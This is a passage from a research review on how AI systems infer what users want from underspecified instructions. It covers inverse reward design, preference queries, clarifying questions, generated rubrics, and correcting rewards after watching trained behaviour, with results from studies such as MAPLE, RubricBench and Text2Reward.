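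The drawback of caution is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including what the researchers call "a giant pot of gold". They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to doing better.

The method is also harder to apply to a generated reward, because the inference relies on Alice having tried her reward and liked the result. When a language model turns one sentence into code, nobody has watched any behaviour yet, so the code is weaker evidence of what the user wants. The method fits better once the user has seen a trained agent's behaviour and approved of it.

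### Choosing between candidate rewards

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) added the questions. In the paper's example, Alice is designing a flight-booking agent. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts her reward until the agent picks the best flight on the training list, a $7 nonstop, and then makes no further changes. Because the agent never wrongly picks an overnight flight during this process, she never adds a penalty for one, and the agent later books her a cheap overnight flight.

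Inverse reward design can't recover the missing penalty because it learns only that the $7 flight is the best on the list, which is true whether or not Alice minds flying overnight. The remedy is to ask her to choose between options she would never have picked. The system offers two rewards that ignore layovers, one of which would book a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice takes the second because the $2 saving is less than the $3 she would pay to avoid flying overnight, and the system learns that she dislikes overnight flights.

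Asking the user to compare the inferior options too can reveal much more than asking only for the best one. If the user names the best of four candidate rewards, there are four possible answers, but a series of pairwise choices can establish which of 24 possible orders the user prefers.

Mindermann and colleagues designed two kinds of question. Alice can choose from a small set of complete rewards, or she can set the weights of one or a few features while the system holds the rest fixed, as if moving a slider and watching the behaviour change. Either way, the system picks the question with the highest expected information gain, the measure that Kobalczyk and colleagues used for verbal questions.

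They tested the method on flight shopping, with 100 flights described by 20 features each, and on navigation in a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. After each of 20 questions, they measured regret in 100 new environments. After as few as five small questions, even ones chosen at random, regret was lower than with full inverse reward design. Larger questions did better at the start, when the best behaviour was still unknown. Choosing questions by information gain improved the results substantially. Building each question one reward at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random questions and took less computation.

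A problem similar to leaving the right reading off the list arose in one result, where the true reward depended on combinations of features but the system assumed a simple weighted sum. Its uncertainty fell, but its regret stayed high. When it considered the right family of rewards, it could infer the combinations even though every question used only weighted sums. The questions can therefore be simpler than the reward, as long as the list of possible rewards includes the right one.

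The tests used simulated designers, whose answers came from the same formula, with the same β, that the system used to interpret them. These conditions are about as favourable as a test can have. The method also can't learn about a feature that never appears in training, so it doesn't solve the lava problem.

Generated rewards also make these questions slow to prepare, because each option requires a training run. In *ICPL* (2024), a language model writes several reward functions, and the system trains an agent on each and makes videos of the results. A ranking of the videos identifies the best and worst rewards, which go into the prompt for the next round. Mindermann and colleagues avoided this wait by computing the behaviour for a pool of rewards in advance, which is feasible for small grids and lists of flights.

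### Starting from the instruction

Neither form of inverse reward design uses language. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, combined the two sources of evidence by letting a language model supply the prior and preference queries refine it. The reward is a weighted sum of concepts that a person can understand. For planning a car journey, there are ten, including safety, scenery, speed and the availability of charging stations. The method works as follows:

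1. The language model reads the instruction and proposes a set of weights. The system repeats this to collect a varied sample.
2. Any other set of weights receives a prior probability that falls with its average distance from the sample.
3. The system shows the user two routes and asks which is better. The user can add an explanation, or decline to answer and say why the question was hard.
4. The system multiplies the Bradley–Terry probability of the user's choices by the language model's probability for each set of weights, which now also takes account of the explanations, and returns to step 3.

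The system ranks the possible pairs by a measure of uncertainty. A language model then goes through the top ten in order and uses the user's earlier comments about difficulty to pick the first pair it predicts the user can answer.

The main comparison was with B-REX, which learns from choices alone. The table shows results after five answers, with instructions in everyday language. Accuracy is the share of new choices that the learned reward predicted correctly. The cost difference, a form of regret, is the extra cost, under the true weights, of planning with the learned weights.

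| Method | Routing: accuracy | Routing: cost difference | Household: accuracy | Household: cost difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-REX (no language) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o-mini | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 3.90 |
| MAPLE with Mistral-Large-2 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| MAPLE with Mistral-7B | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

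In routing, adding language cut the cost difference by about half to two-thirds, depending on the model. In the household task, where a robot moves around a simulated home and should avoid things like putting plates on the floor, the best model reduced the difference from 1.40 to 0.55. GPT-4o-mini raised it to 3.90 because it inferred badly wrong weights from some instructions, even though its accuracy was still slightly above the baseline's. So a reward can predict most of a user's choices and still lead to far worse behaviour.

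*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a harmful prior in more detail. A language model wrote a reward for a simulated walker and correctly identified speed, posture and height as the relevant factors. But the reward penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second, and early in training it favoured standing still. Learning from preferences then had to undo part of the prior before it could improve the walker's behaviour.

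Mahmud and colleagues measured the angle between the weights MAPLE learned and the true weights, which shows whether the relative importance of the concepts is right. In the routing task, the angle hardly changed as the number of answers grew. They conclude that language alone was almost enough to set the direction of the weights, and that the choices mostly calibrated their size.

This matters because the direction of the weights determines the behaviour. Doubling every weight doubles every route's score, so the ranking stays the same. The overall size of the weights matters only if the reward has another part, such as a fixed bonus for reaching the destination, or if the system needs to predict how firmly the user will choose. If the finding is right, most of the later questions did little to change which route the planner would pick.

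The instructions in this experiment were unusually complete, so the result doesn't show that choices add little in general. The researchers generated descriptions from sets of true weights, such as a preference for "safe and scenic" routes with moderate attention to speed and little to time, then rewrote them in a more conversational style. Choices ought to help most when the user gives the model far less information, as in "find me a nice route".

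Besides choosing, the simulated users named the concept that had most influenced each choice in the household task, and sometimes mentioned their type of car in the routing task. B-REX received neither these remarks nor the instruction, so the table doesn't separate their value from that of the choices. The pairs used for the table were also random, so the results don't measure how well the system selects questions.

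A separate experiment tested how pairs were selected. In routing, simulated users could answer about 64% of all pairs, but only 43% of those that ranked highest for uncertainty. Filtering with the language model raised this to 58%. Mistral-7B recognised 65% of the answerable pairs but only 30% of the unanswerable ones, which is slightly worse than guessing overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best overall, at 72% and 62%. When it filtered the pairs, MAPLE learned clearly faster in routing but only slightly faster in the household task.

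### Aiming questions at what earlier teaching missed

MAPLE spreads its questions over all the weights. A system could save effort if it knew which parts of the reward the user had already made clear. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, developed a way to identify those parts from demonstrations. Suppose someone guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table. The cup stays upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies widely. Either the person doesn't care about the laptop or they were too busy watching the cup, and the demonstrations fit both explanations equally well.

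The method measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this variance with that of simulated demonstrators who do and don't pay attention to the feature, and flags features that look neglected. A language model first removes features that have nothing to do with the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

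In a study by Merker and colleagues with 12 people and a real robot arm, the resulting rewards improved only when the robot named the feature. The average change was +0.021 on a scale where 1 spans the full range of true rewards among the test trajectories. It was −0.018 when the robot just asked for more demonstrations, and −0.016 when it showed its current behaviour first. These effects are small and depend on how the system used the demonstrations. After naming a feature, the robot gave it more weight when learning from the new demonstrations. Without that adjustment, the change after naming the feature was −0.017. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Participants didn't find requests that named the feature significantly less demanding. Five preferred these requests, five preferred to see the robot's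 behaviour, and two preferred no guidance.

Asking for another demonstration also puts the work back on a person who has already found the feature hard to convey. A follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), keeps the diagnosis but replaces the demonstrations with choices. The robot edits its prior over the weights by keeping what it has learned about the features the person handled consistently, discarding its estimates for the neglected ones, and pulling the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. The remaining uncertainty is then mostly about the neglected features, so the usual rule of maximising information gain selects pairs that differ in those. The robot also tells the user which feature it is unsure about and asks them to focus on it.

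The discarded information was misleading. If the cup often passed close to the laptop, an ordinary learner infers that the laptop doesn't matter and uses its first few questions to correct that error.

The simulations covered 20 combinations of neglected features in two scenes, one with coffee and one in which the arm carries a sharp utensil near a stove and a person. Compared with the standard method, the edited prior improved the normalised reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8% after four questions, in one combination where the robot had learned neither to keep its distance from the person nor to point the utensil away, but the averages are a better guide to what a user could expect. The edited prior also did better on a real arm that carried a knife in a kitchen and was meant to keep it away from the stove and a cat. When the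 earlier teaching had neglected the cat, the standard method still brought the knife much closer to the cat after ten questions than the edited prior did.

A second study, also with 12 people, tested the edited prior and the explanation separately and together. Each significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions (p < 0.001 for both), and combining them improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). The explanation also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the average workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. The edited prior had no effect on workload. Participants did not significantly prefer any version. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without help.

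That unease points to a real weakness. In the simulations, explanations helped at first, but when the robot had only one neglected feature to learn about, performance peaked early and then declined. If the user looks only at the laptop, the robot can learn from the answers that distance from the laptop is good, but not how much distance is worth a tilted cup. The weight on the laptop keeps growing at the expense of the other features, and the ratio between them remains undetermined, as with the delivery robots. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the user's attention as the robot learns, but they have not tested this.

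The study also made the robot's task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers told the robot which feature was neglected, and a simulated teacher supplied the flawed demonstrations. In the simulations, where the robot had to identify the neglected feature itself, wrongly flagging a feature threw away good information and set the robot back at the start. Participants received a list of four goals to apply, so the study measures how well people can pass on a preference they were given, not how well they can work out their own. This is common in the field, and *CRED* (2026) also gave its 25 participants instructions that the researchers had chosen to define the true reward.

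A system that starts from a typed instruction has no demonstrations to measure. MAPLE's repeated samples could serve a similar purpose, since a weight that varies a lot between samples is probably one the instruction didn't specify. But the model might make the same wrong guess every time, and then the weight would appear to be specified when it wasn't.

### Questions that people can answer

A statistically ideal question can be useless in practice if the user can't answer it reliably. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast a user wants it to move. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely, so the robot tries to halve the range by asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A perfectly reliable answer would rule out half the possibilities, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart.

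They traced the problem to volume removal, a popular method that picks the question expected to eliminate the most candidate rewards. They proved that no question scores higher by this measure than one offering the user two identical options, although the answer would carry no information. The method had worked in earlier research only because the search usually got stuck on some other question before reaching that one.

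Information gain avoids this, because it can be written as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − user's own uncertainty about the answer

Asking the user to choose between two identical options gains no information, because the user is as unsure of the answer as the robot is. In the Ant example, with a prior of 0.7 for the belly reading, the robot expects the user to choose the belly clip with probability 0.65, an uncertainty of 0.93 bits. Either type of user would pick their preferred clip with probability 0.88, an uncertainty of 0.53 bits. The gain is the difference, about 0.4 bits. Clips that differ more obviously would increase the gain by making the user surer.

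Fifteen people tried both methods on simulated driving and throwing tasks, and twelve tried them on a real robot. They answered 15 questions from each method in random order. In all three tasks, they rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier (p < 0.005). For driving and throwing, they also watched the behaviour each method produced and preferred the behaviour from information gain (p < 0.05). The easier questions thus produced better rewards, presumably because people made fewer mistakes.

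This helps explain why MAPLE's top-ranked pairs were so hard to answer. MAPLE scores each pair by the probability that the user picks the less likely option, averaged over the sampled weights. The score is highest, at 0.5, when every sampled reward rates the two routes as equal, which is when the user can't choose. The language model's filter was therefore fixing a problem that the ranking had partly caused. Mahmud and colleagues note that other rankings would work with their system, and information gain seems the obvious one to try.

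Another simple improvement is to let users say that the options are about equal. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, this consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. The formula for interpreting the reply assumes that users can't notice differences below a certain size, so "about equal" is evidence that the two rewards are close.

A faster way to collect preferences can also be harder to use. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) let ten experts compare whole groups of behaviours in an interactive display. They gave 86.7% more preferences than they did when comparing pairs for the same amount of time, and the trained agents earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs. However, the experts rated pairs as easier to use. All ten worked with reinforcement learning, so an ordinary user might benefit less from the display.

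Questions also affect what users believe the robot has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned where to stack the dishes but is unsure how high to carry them. The most informative pair of clips may include one in which it fails to stack them, and the user then concludes that it has learned nothing. The paper's method adds to the information gain a term that favours pairs consistent with what the robot already knows. In a study, 10 participants found these questions easier and more revealing than purely informative ones (p < 0.01 for both), and rated the final behaviour about the same. An accurate impression of what the system has understood is useful in itself to someone who has to decide whether a reward is ready for training.

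The last decision is when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop when the result is negative for every remaining question. Looking one question ahead is enough, because on average each answer leaves less for later questions to reveal. If the best question isn't worth asking now, a longer series of questions won't be either.

With the Ant, suppose the system asks a question only when it expects to gain more than 0.2 bits. The first question has an expected gain of 0.4 bits, so the system asks it. If the user picks the belly clip, the probability of that reading rises to 0.95, and asking the same question again would gain only 0.11 bits, so the system stops and writes the reward. If the user picks the other clip, which is the less expected answer, the probability of the belly reading drops to 0.24, and the system asks again because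 another question would gain 0.36 bits. To set the threshold, someone must express the user's time and patience in bits, and the rule counts a bit about a trivial feature as equal to a bit about a dangerous one.

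## The case for inferring the intent without asking

When no question is worth the user's time, the system has to write the reward from what it already has. The case for inferring the intent without asking is that this should be the normal situation. People leave details out because they expect the listener to fill them in, and most of those details are obvious. Context and past behaviour often settle the rest. A question gives the user work that a capable model could do itself, and the user's answer may be wrong anyway, as with the rule about .com addresses.

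Current models are good at filling in obvious omissions. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had three models build block structures from instructions that sometimes omitted a colour or a number. For example, a speaker might ask for three blue blocks and then for a second stack of two, without naming the second stack's colour. One simulated speaker, Pragmatic Pia, left out a detail only when it matched the structure just built. Without any examples, GPT 5.1 filled in the matching detail in 98% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 88.8%.

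### Reasoning from the choice of words

What a speaker chose not to say is also evidence. If Alice announces that she ate some of the cookies, Bob concludes that a few are left, because otherwise she would have said "all". Linguists call this pragmatic inference. *How to talk so AI will learn* applies a standard model of it, the Rational Speech Acts framework, to rewards. The model starts with a literal listener, who accepts every reading the words allow. A speaker picks words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the words to the meaning:

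P(reading given the words) ∝ P(speaker picks those words given the reading) × P(reading)

In the messy desk example, suppose the user wants either to tidy the items or to wipe the surface, with equal probability. "Clean up the desk" fits both readings, while "wipe the desk" fits only the second. Suppose also that users pick each phrase in proportion to the chance that a literal listener would understand it correctly. A user who wants the surface wiped then says "wipe the desk" two-thirds of the time and "clean up the desk" one-third of the time. A user who wants the items tidied always says "clean up the desk". On hearing "clean up the desk", the model should therefore, without asking, lower the probability of wiping from 1/2 to (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4.

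The paper's speakers are mushroom guides who want tourists to pick well. A guide can give an instruction (take the spotted red one) or a description (blue mushrooms are worth −2). Which helps more depends on the horizon H, the number of patches the tourist will visit:

usefulness = (1/H) × reward in the visible patch + (1 − 1/H) × expected reward in later patches

An instruction is best when there is only one patch, because only the visible mushrooms matter, but a description is usually better when there are four, because later patches carry three-quarters of the weight. A listener can therefore infer from the form of the advice how widely to apply it. This is useful for a generated reward because training applies the reward in many situations the user never had in mind.

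In an online experiment, 99 participants gave 2,772 pieces of advice, and they did favour instructions for one patch and descriptions for several. The researchers then compared how well different listeners would choose in future patches, where always picking the best mushroom would earn about 1.75 on average. The literal listener earned 0.79. A pragmatic listener that inferred both the horizon and the reward earned 0.94, more than listeners that assumed a fixed horizon. When the listeners also learned from experience, total regret after 25 choices was 12.14 with no advice, 10.23 when they took the advice literally and 9.55 when they inferred the horizon. Most of the benefit came from the literal content of the advice, and pragmatic inference added a smaller amount.

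The conditions also favoured inference. Participants knew the true reward and picked their advice from short menus, so the listener could compare it with every alternative, whereas a typed instruction has no such menu. The method also depends on a correct model of the speaker, and even here the model was slightly wrong. It predicted that guides would exaggerate when this helped the tourist, but they often preferred a true description to a more useful false one.

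### Adding evidence from behaviour

When an instruction leaves the intent unclear, a demonstration may help. *Masked IRL* tests this with a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. GPT-5 clarifies the vague command by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. If several interpretations could explain why the two differ, it is supposed to return them all. GPT-4o then marks which of 19 numbers describing the scene matter for the clarified command. For "Stay away from the laptop", those are the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand.

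The list of relevant numbers, called a mask, shapes the reward through an extra term in training:

total loss = mismatch with the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when irrelevant numbers change

During training, the system adds random noise to each number outside the mask and penalises any resulting change in the reward. This stops it from learning coincidences in the demonstrations, such as a detour that happened to pass close to the person. λ sets the weight of the mask relative to the demonstrations.

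The test of vague commands used six preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Some commands omitted the object ("Stay close") and others the relation ("Table"). Over five rounds, GPT-5's proposals included the right command 76.4% of the time. Random guessing would get a missing object right a third of the time and a missing relation half the time, so the demonstrations helped. The next table shows how well the masks matched the truth. Precision is the share of the numbers marked by GPT-4o that mattered, recall is the share of important numbers that it marked, and F1 combines the two.

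| Instruction given to GPT-4o | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

Clarification closed about half of the gap in F1, but recall fell slightly. GPT-4o marks too much when the command is vague and seldom misses the important object. It marks less when the command is clarified, and it can leave out the right object if the clarification names the wrong one.

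An irrelevant number in the mask can let a false correlation into the reward, but more demonstrations can correct this. If the mask omits the laptop's position, though, training pushes the reward to ignore the object the user wanted the robot to avoid. The demonstrations still counteract this, because the penalty is soft. A harsher version that deleted the unmarked numbers performed poorly with GPT-4o's masks.

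GPT-5's answers also gave little indication that they might be wrong. They contained an average of 1.12 candidates per case, so there was almost always only one reading, but nearly a quarter of the answers did not include the right one. PLGA, by contrast, measures its uncertainty before it adopts its best explanation of a demonstration.

On new preferences, rewards trained with both the clarified commands and the masks picked the better of two trajectories 21.4% more often than a standard method trained on the vague commands. That figure combines the benefits of clarifying and masking. It also overstates the benefit of clarifying, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of the five rounds, which they could identify only by knowing the right answers.

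In a separate experiment on a real robot arm, mask errors increased regret even when the instructions were clear. Compared with the standard method, perfect masks cut regret by 59.4% and GPT-4o's masks cut it by 44.8%, so the remaining regret was about a third higher with GPT-4o's masks. The approach also needs a demonstration, which someone who only types a sentence into a reward generator hasn't given.

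### Covering several readings at once

When it is unclear which reading of a request is right, a model might answer each one. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning About Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to respond with up to five interpretations, each paired with its answer. In one example, a passage about the singer Hilary Duff mentions her husband and her son, and the user asks "What is his name?" The model should give both names and state which question each one answers.

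When a question is ambiguous, the training reward is recall, the share of valid answers the model gives, so naming only the husband, one of two valid answers, earns 0.5. When the question is clear, the reward is precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, so giving one wrong answer alongside the correct one also earns 0.5. The training data must include the valid answers but doesn't need written interpretations or clarifying questions.

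On ambiguous questions about passages, the trained model covered every valid answer 61.0% of the time, compared with 50.4% for the best untrained model, which was far larger. On requests for database queries, it did so 74.1% of the time on one set of databases and 49.1% on a second set that it had not trained on. Human annotators found that about nine in ten interpretations matched the answers paired with them. On clear questions about passages, however, most of the answers the model listed were spurious, with a precision of only 40.7%.

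Saparina and Lapata also report that their model beat a system that asks clarifying questions, by 83.0 to 75.1 on similarity to the correct answers. This isn't good evidence against asking, because the two systems used different underlying models and about 88% of the test questions were clear.

A list of answers works because the user can pick from it, but picking from a list is itself a preference query. A system that asks nothing has to merge the readings into one reward, which works badly for the Ant. Averaging R_belly and R_back cancels the orientation terms and leaves 3l + q. This is R_none, the reward a model produces when it does not detect the choice between belly and back. Planning for the worst case, as in inverse reward design, gives 3l + q − |u|. An Ant lying still on its side (u = 0), which neither user wanted, would then score 4, while one lying on its belly or back would score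 3.

Merging is more promising when the readings are compatible, as the criteria in a rubric often are. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model to write criteria in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. Each role sees the request and a sample response, writes three to seven yes/no criteria and weights each from 1 to 3. The method then pools the criteria and deletes exact duplicates. It keeps similar criteria, on the theory that agreement between roles indicates importance, and it also keeps contradictory ones.

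One request in the paper asks for the investment strategy and history of every company listed on NASDAQ. A rubric from a single generic evaluator rewards listing all the companies, yet a short overview of Apple and Amazon passes it. The pooled rubric rewards admitting that the task is impractical and proposing a narrower scope.

With GPT-OSS-120B, the pooled rubrics picked the better response in 74.5% of cases on RewardBench-2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 64.4% for single-evaluator rubrics. The number of criteria doesn't explain this gain, because a smaller model scored 51.2% when it pooled rubrics from the five roles but 43.9% when it pooled five rubrics written as the same generic evaluator. The pooled rubrics also worked better as a training reward. A 3-billion-parameter model that started at 25.6 on a set of hard medical questions reached 32.1 with them and 28.7 with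 single-evaluator rubrics.

But these roles represent different views of what makes a response good, not different users with different wants. Only one of the five is a user, and that user is generic. An educator and a linguist can notice that a response is vague or unsupported, but neither knows which way up the user wants the Ant to lie.

### How much of the gap is poor rubric writing

The success of the five roles suggests that many faults in generated rewards have nothing to do with hidden intent. Comparing rubrics that models and people write from the same prompt can test this. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses in which the worse one often looks better, for instance because it is longer or more neatly formatted. Human experts wrote a rubric for each pair from the instruction alone. Judge models then chose between the responses with no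 rubric, with their own rubric, or with the human one.

| Judge model | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The human writers knew nothing about the user that the models didn't, so their lead of 22 to 28 points must come from being better at working out what the instruction implied. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks even if nobody mentions them. Across five methods for generating rubrics, the models recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they wrote matched no human criterion. Sampling more rubrics barely helped, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32.

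Medical rubrics show a similar pattern. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for health questions and compared them with physicians' rubrics. By a fairly lenient measure of similarity, the model missed 56% of the physicians' criteria. For a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit, its rubric rewarded advice to transfer her urgently but not advice to work with the staff there while waiting. Showing the model the physicians' rubrics for similar questions reduced the misses to 41%. Scores from the generated rubrics also correlated better with scores from the physicians' rubrics (0.55, up from 0.43).

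*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) lists the usual faults: poor coverage, criteria that mix several qualities, criteria that favour the worse response, and repetition. A better writer could fix all of these without learning anything about the user. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, automate some of the repairs. They have a model write a response that meets every criterion in the rubric, have a reviewer look for what it still lacks, and turn the omissions into new criteria. To weed out bad criteria, they measure an "edge":

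edge = pass rate of a stronger model's responses − pass rate of a weaker model's responses

A criterion's edge is the share of the stronger model's responses that meet it minus the share of the weaker model's. If 80% of the stronger model's responses and 30% of the weaker model's meet a criterion, its edge is 0.5. The method drops any criterion with an edge below −0.10. The resulting rubrics agreed with experts' rubrics 9% better than those of the best rival method. The edge is a sensible test of quality, but on matters of taste it only reflects what the stronger model tends to write.

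*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the gap between a judge's own rubrics and human ones is mostly about how they are written. Its system collects about 1,000 criteria by identifying what separates the preferred response from the rejected one in some 36,600 pairs, concentrating on the pairs that are hardest for it. For a new prompt, it selects six criteria before seeing any response. On *RubricBench*, with the same judge throughout, these criteria scored 82.8%, compared with 59.0% for the judge's own rubrics and 83.1% for the human ones. The system closed almost the whole gap without asking users any questions.

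Much of the benefit came from the weights. When Sun and colleagues kept the selected criteria but weighted them all equally, accuracy dropped to 64.3%. Instructions rarely specify weights, as in the delivery robot example, but data about what people usually prefer can supply reasonable ones.

### Where inference runs out of evidence

*RubricBench* can't settle whether to ask or infer, because it leaves out most of the cases in which asking would help. Two annotators wrote separate rubrics, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on and removed any that were subjective or ambiguous. The remaining criteria describe what almost any user would want. Even so, when Sun and colleagues examined the 42 pairs that both their system and the human rubrics got wrong, they attributed 18 to taste that no criterion could capture. There are probably more such pairs, since a rubric can get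 a matter of taste right by luck.

When a model silently guesses the intent, the rubric it generates can also penalise responses that ask for clarification. One *RubricBench* prompt reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The human rubric rewards a response that asks for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it fails that response and passes one that assumes 3%. The learned criteria also favoured a confident calculation over a clarifying question when a user pasted 29 unlabelled numbers. Training on rewards like these would teach a model to guess when information is missing.

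In the block-building game, whether guessing is better than asking depends on the speaker. Bila and colleagues also included Literal Lisa, whose omissions don't follow Pia's rule. For 8 of her 12 incomplete instructions, the obvious filling is wrong. A correct structure scores 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5. A builder who guesses correctly with probability p can expect 20p − 10 points, while asking and then building correctly scores 5, so guessing is better only if p is above 0.75. GPT 5.1's 98% accuracy with Pia gives an expected 9.6 points per instruction. With Lisa, choosing the obvious filling is right a third of the time and loses an average of 3.3 points per instruction. The models gave lower confidence ratings with Lisa, but they did not use this to decide well when to ask. Some asked too often with both speakers, and others kept guessing.

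The builders saw the intended structure after each attempt, so they could learn what Lisa was like, but a model that receives one instruction from a new user has only its knowledge of people in general. Suppose 70% of users who ask the Ant to lie down want it on its belly. The best policy without asking is to write R_belly every time, which gives the other 30% a regret of 2, or 0.6 on average over all users. A more capable model might estimate the 70% more accurately, but it could not reduce the average regret, because both groups typed the same words. A record of the user's earlier requests might show which group the user belongs to, if they have asked for something similar before.

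## The case for generating a reward first and correcting it from behaviour

A wrong guess does less harm if the user can correct it. If the system trains on R_belly and shows each user the result, the 70% who wanted the Ant on its belly don't have to answer a question, and the other 30% can object.

The main argument for generating a reward first and correcting it from behaviour is that people often find out what they want by looking at results. Someone clearing a desk may put the papers in one corner, dislike it and move them. They could not have described the final arrangement to a robot at the start.

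Many gaps in an instruction are also hard to foresee. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, argued on the podcast TalkRL that reinforcement learning treats the reward as a specification of the best behaviour in every situation that could arise, but nobody who writes a reward has checked every situation. In practice, according to *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), a designer chooses a reward, eventually comes across an unusual environment where it encourages the wrong behaviour, revises the reward, and repeats the process. A question before training can cover only what the model or the user has already imagined. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) adds that before training begins, people are least certain what information would help an agent.

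### Text2Reward's feedback loop

Xie and colleagues built this kind of correction into Text2Reward, the system that trained the Ant. The loop works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes reward code from the instruction.
2. A standard algorithm trains a policy on that reward.
3. The user watches a video of the trained policy and sees a graph of its progress during training, but never sees the code.
4. The user describes in ordinary language what went wrong or what they would prefer.
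5. The system adds the comment to the next prompt, GPT-4 rewrites the reward, and a new training run begins.

For the Ant, the user commented that "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up". GPT-4 rewrote the reward, and the newly trained Ant lay the way the user wanted. Taken literally, the comment contradicts itself, because a torso with its top facing down has its bottom facing up. The correction still worked, but the example shows that a correction can be as ambiguous as the original instruction.

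The other test used the stacking task, in which the robot has to let go of the cube at the end. The researchers tested three reward functions that GPT-4 had written after seeing an expert's reward code for a different task, and three it had written without an example. Neither set solved the task reliably at first. After two rounds of comments, the success rate for the rewards written with an example rose from about 0% to about 100%. The rewards written without an example improved less, which Xie and colleagues attribute to their lower initial quality. They suggest that GPT-4 could first write a simple reward for each stage of the task and then add details in response to comments.

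The stacking instruction was clear, so this result is evidence about repairing poor reward code but little evidence about resolving ambiguity. It still supports correcting from behaviour, because a user who sees the robot holding on to the cube can object without knowing whether GPT-4 misread the instruction or wrote bad code.

The evidence is thin, though. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves. They commented only on what an ordinary user would see, but they knew how rewards work and could probably tell which comments would help. They tried the loop on one ambiguous instruction and one difficult task, and did not compare it with asking clarifying questions first.

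### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence that people learn what they want from seeing results. It studies how people judge a language model's output, and it introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write pass/fail checks, which amount to a rubric without weights. GPT-4 suggests criteria, and the developer edits them and grades a sample of outputs as good or bad. GPT-4 writes several possible checks for each criterion, and EvalGen keeps the one that agrees best with the developer's grades.

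Nine industry practitioners each had up to 40 minutes with the tool. The model they were checking, GPT-3.5-Turbo, had to extract up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. Its prompt included an instruction not to extract hashtags.

The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them first failed any output that included an entity that was not a proper noun, but later decided that only most of the entities had to be proper nouns.

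The hashtag rule caused a different problem. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant did not want Nike extracted at all, while another wanted Nike without the symbol. Both received the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and so matched only the second participant's intent. The first participant could state the rule precisely only after grading several outputs. A third, unsure how to handle such cases, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." A clarifying question about "#Nike" might have settled the matter in advance, but only if someone had thought to ask it.

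Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before they judge any outputs. They also doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, and compare this to a court, where new cases keep raising new questions. The study did not establish this second claim, since the sessions lasted about an hour and only some participants went back to revise their checks.

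If they are right, a rubric that stays fixed throughout training has a serious weakness, because its writer has seen at most the untrained model's outputs. Training changes the outputs, and new kinds of output led the participants to revise their criteria. For example, in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, training on a medical rubric made the answers much less concise. Someone who read a few answers partway through training might have added a criterion for length.

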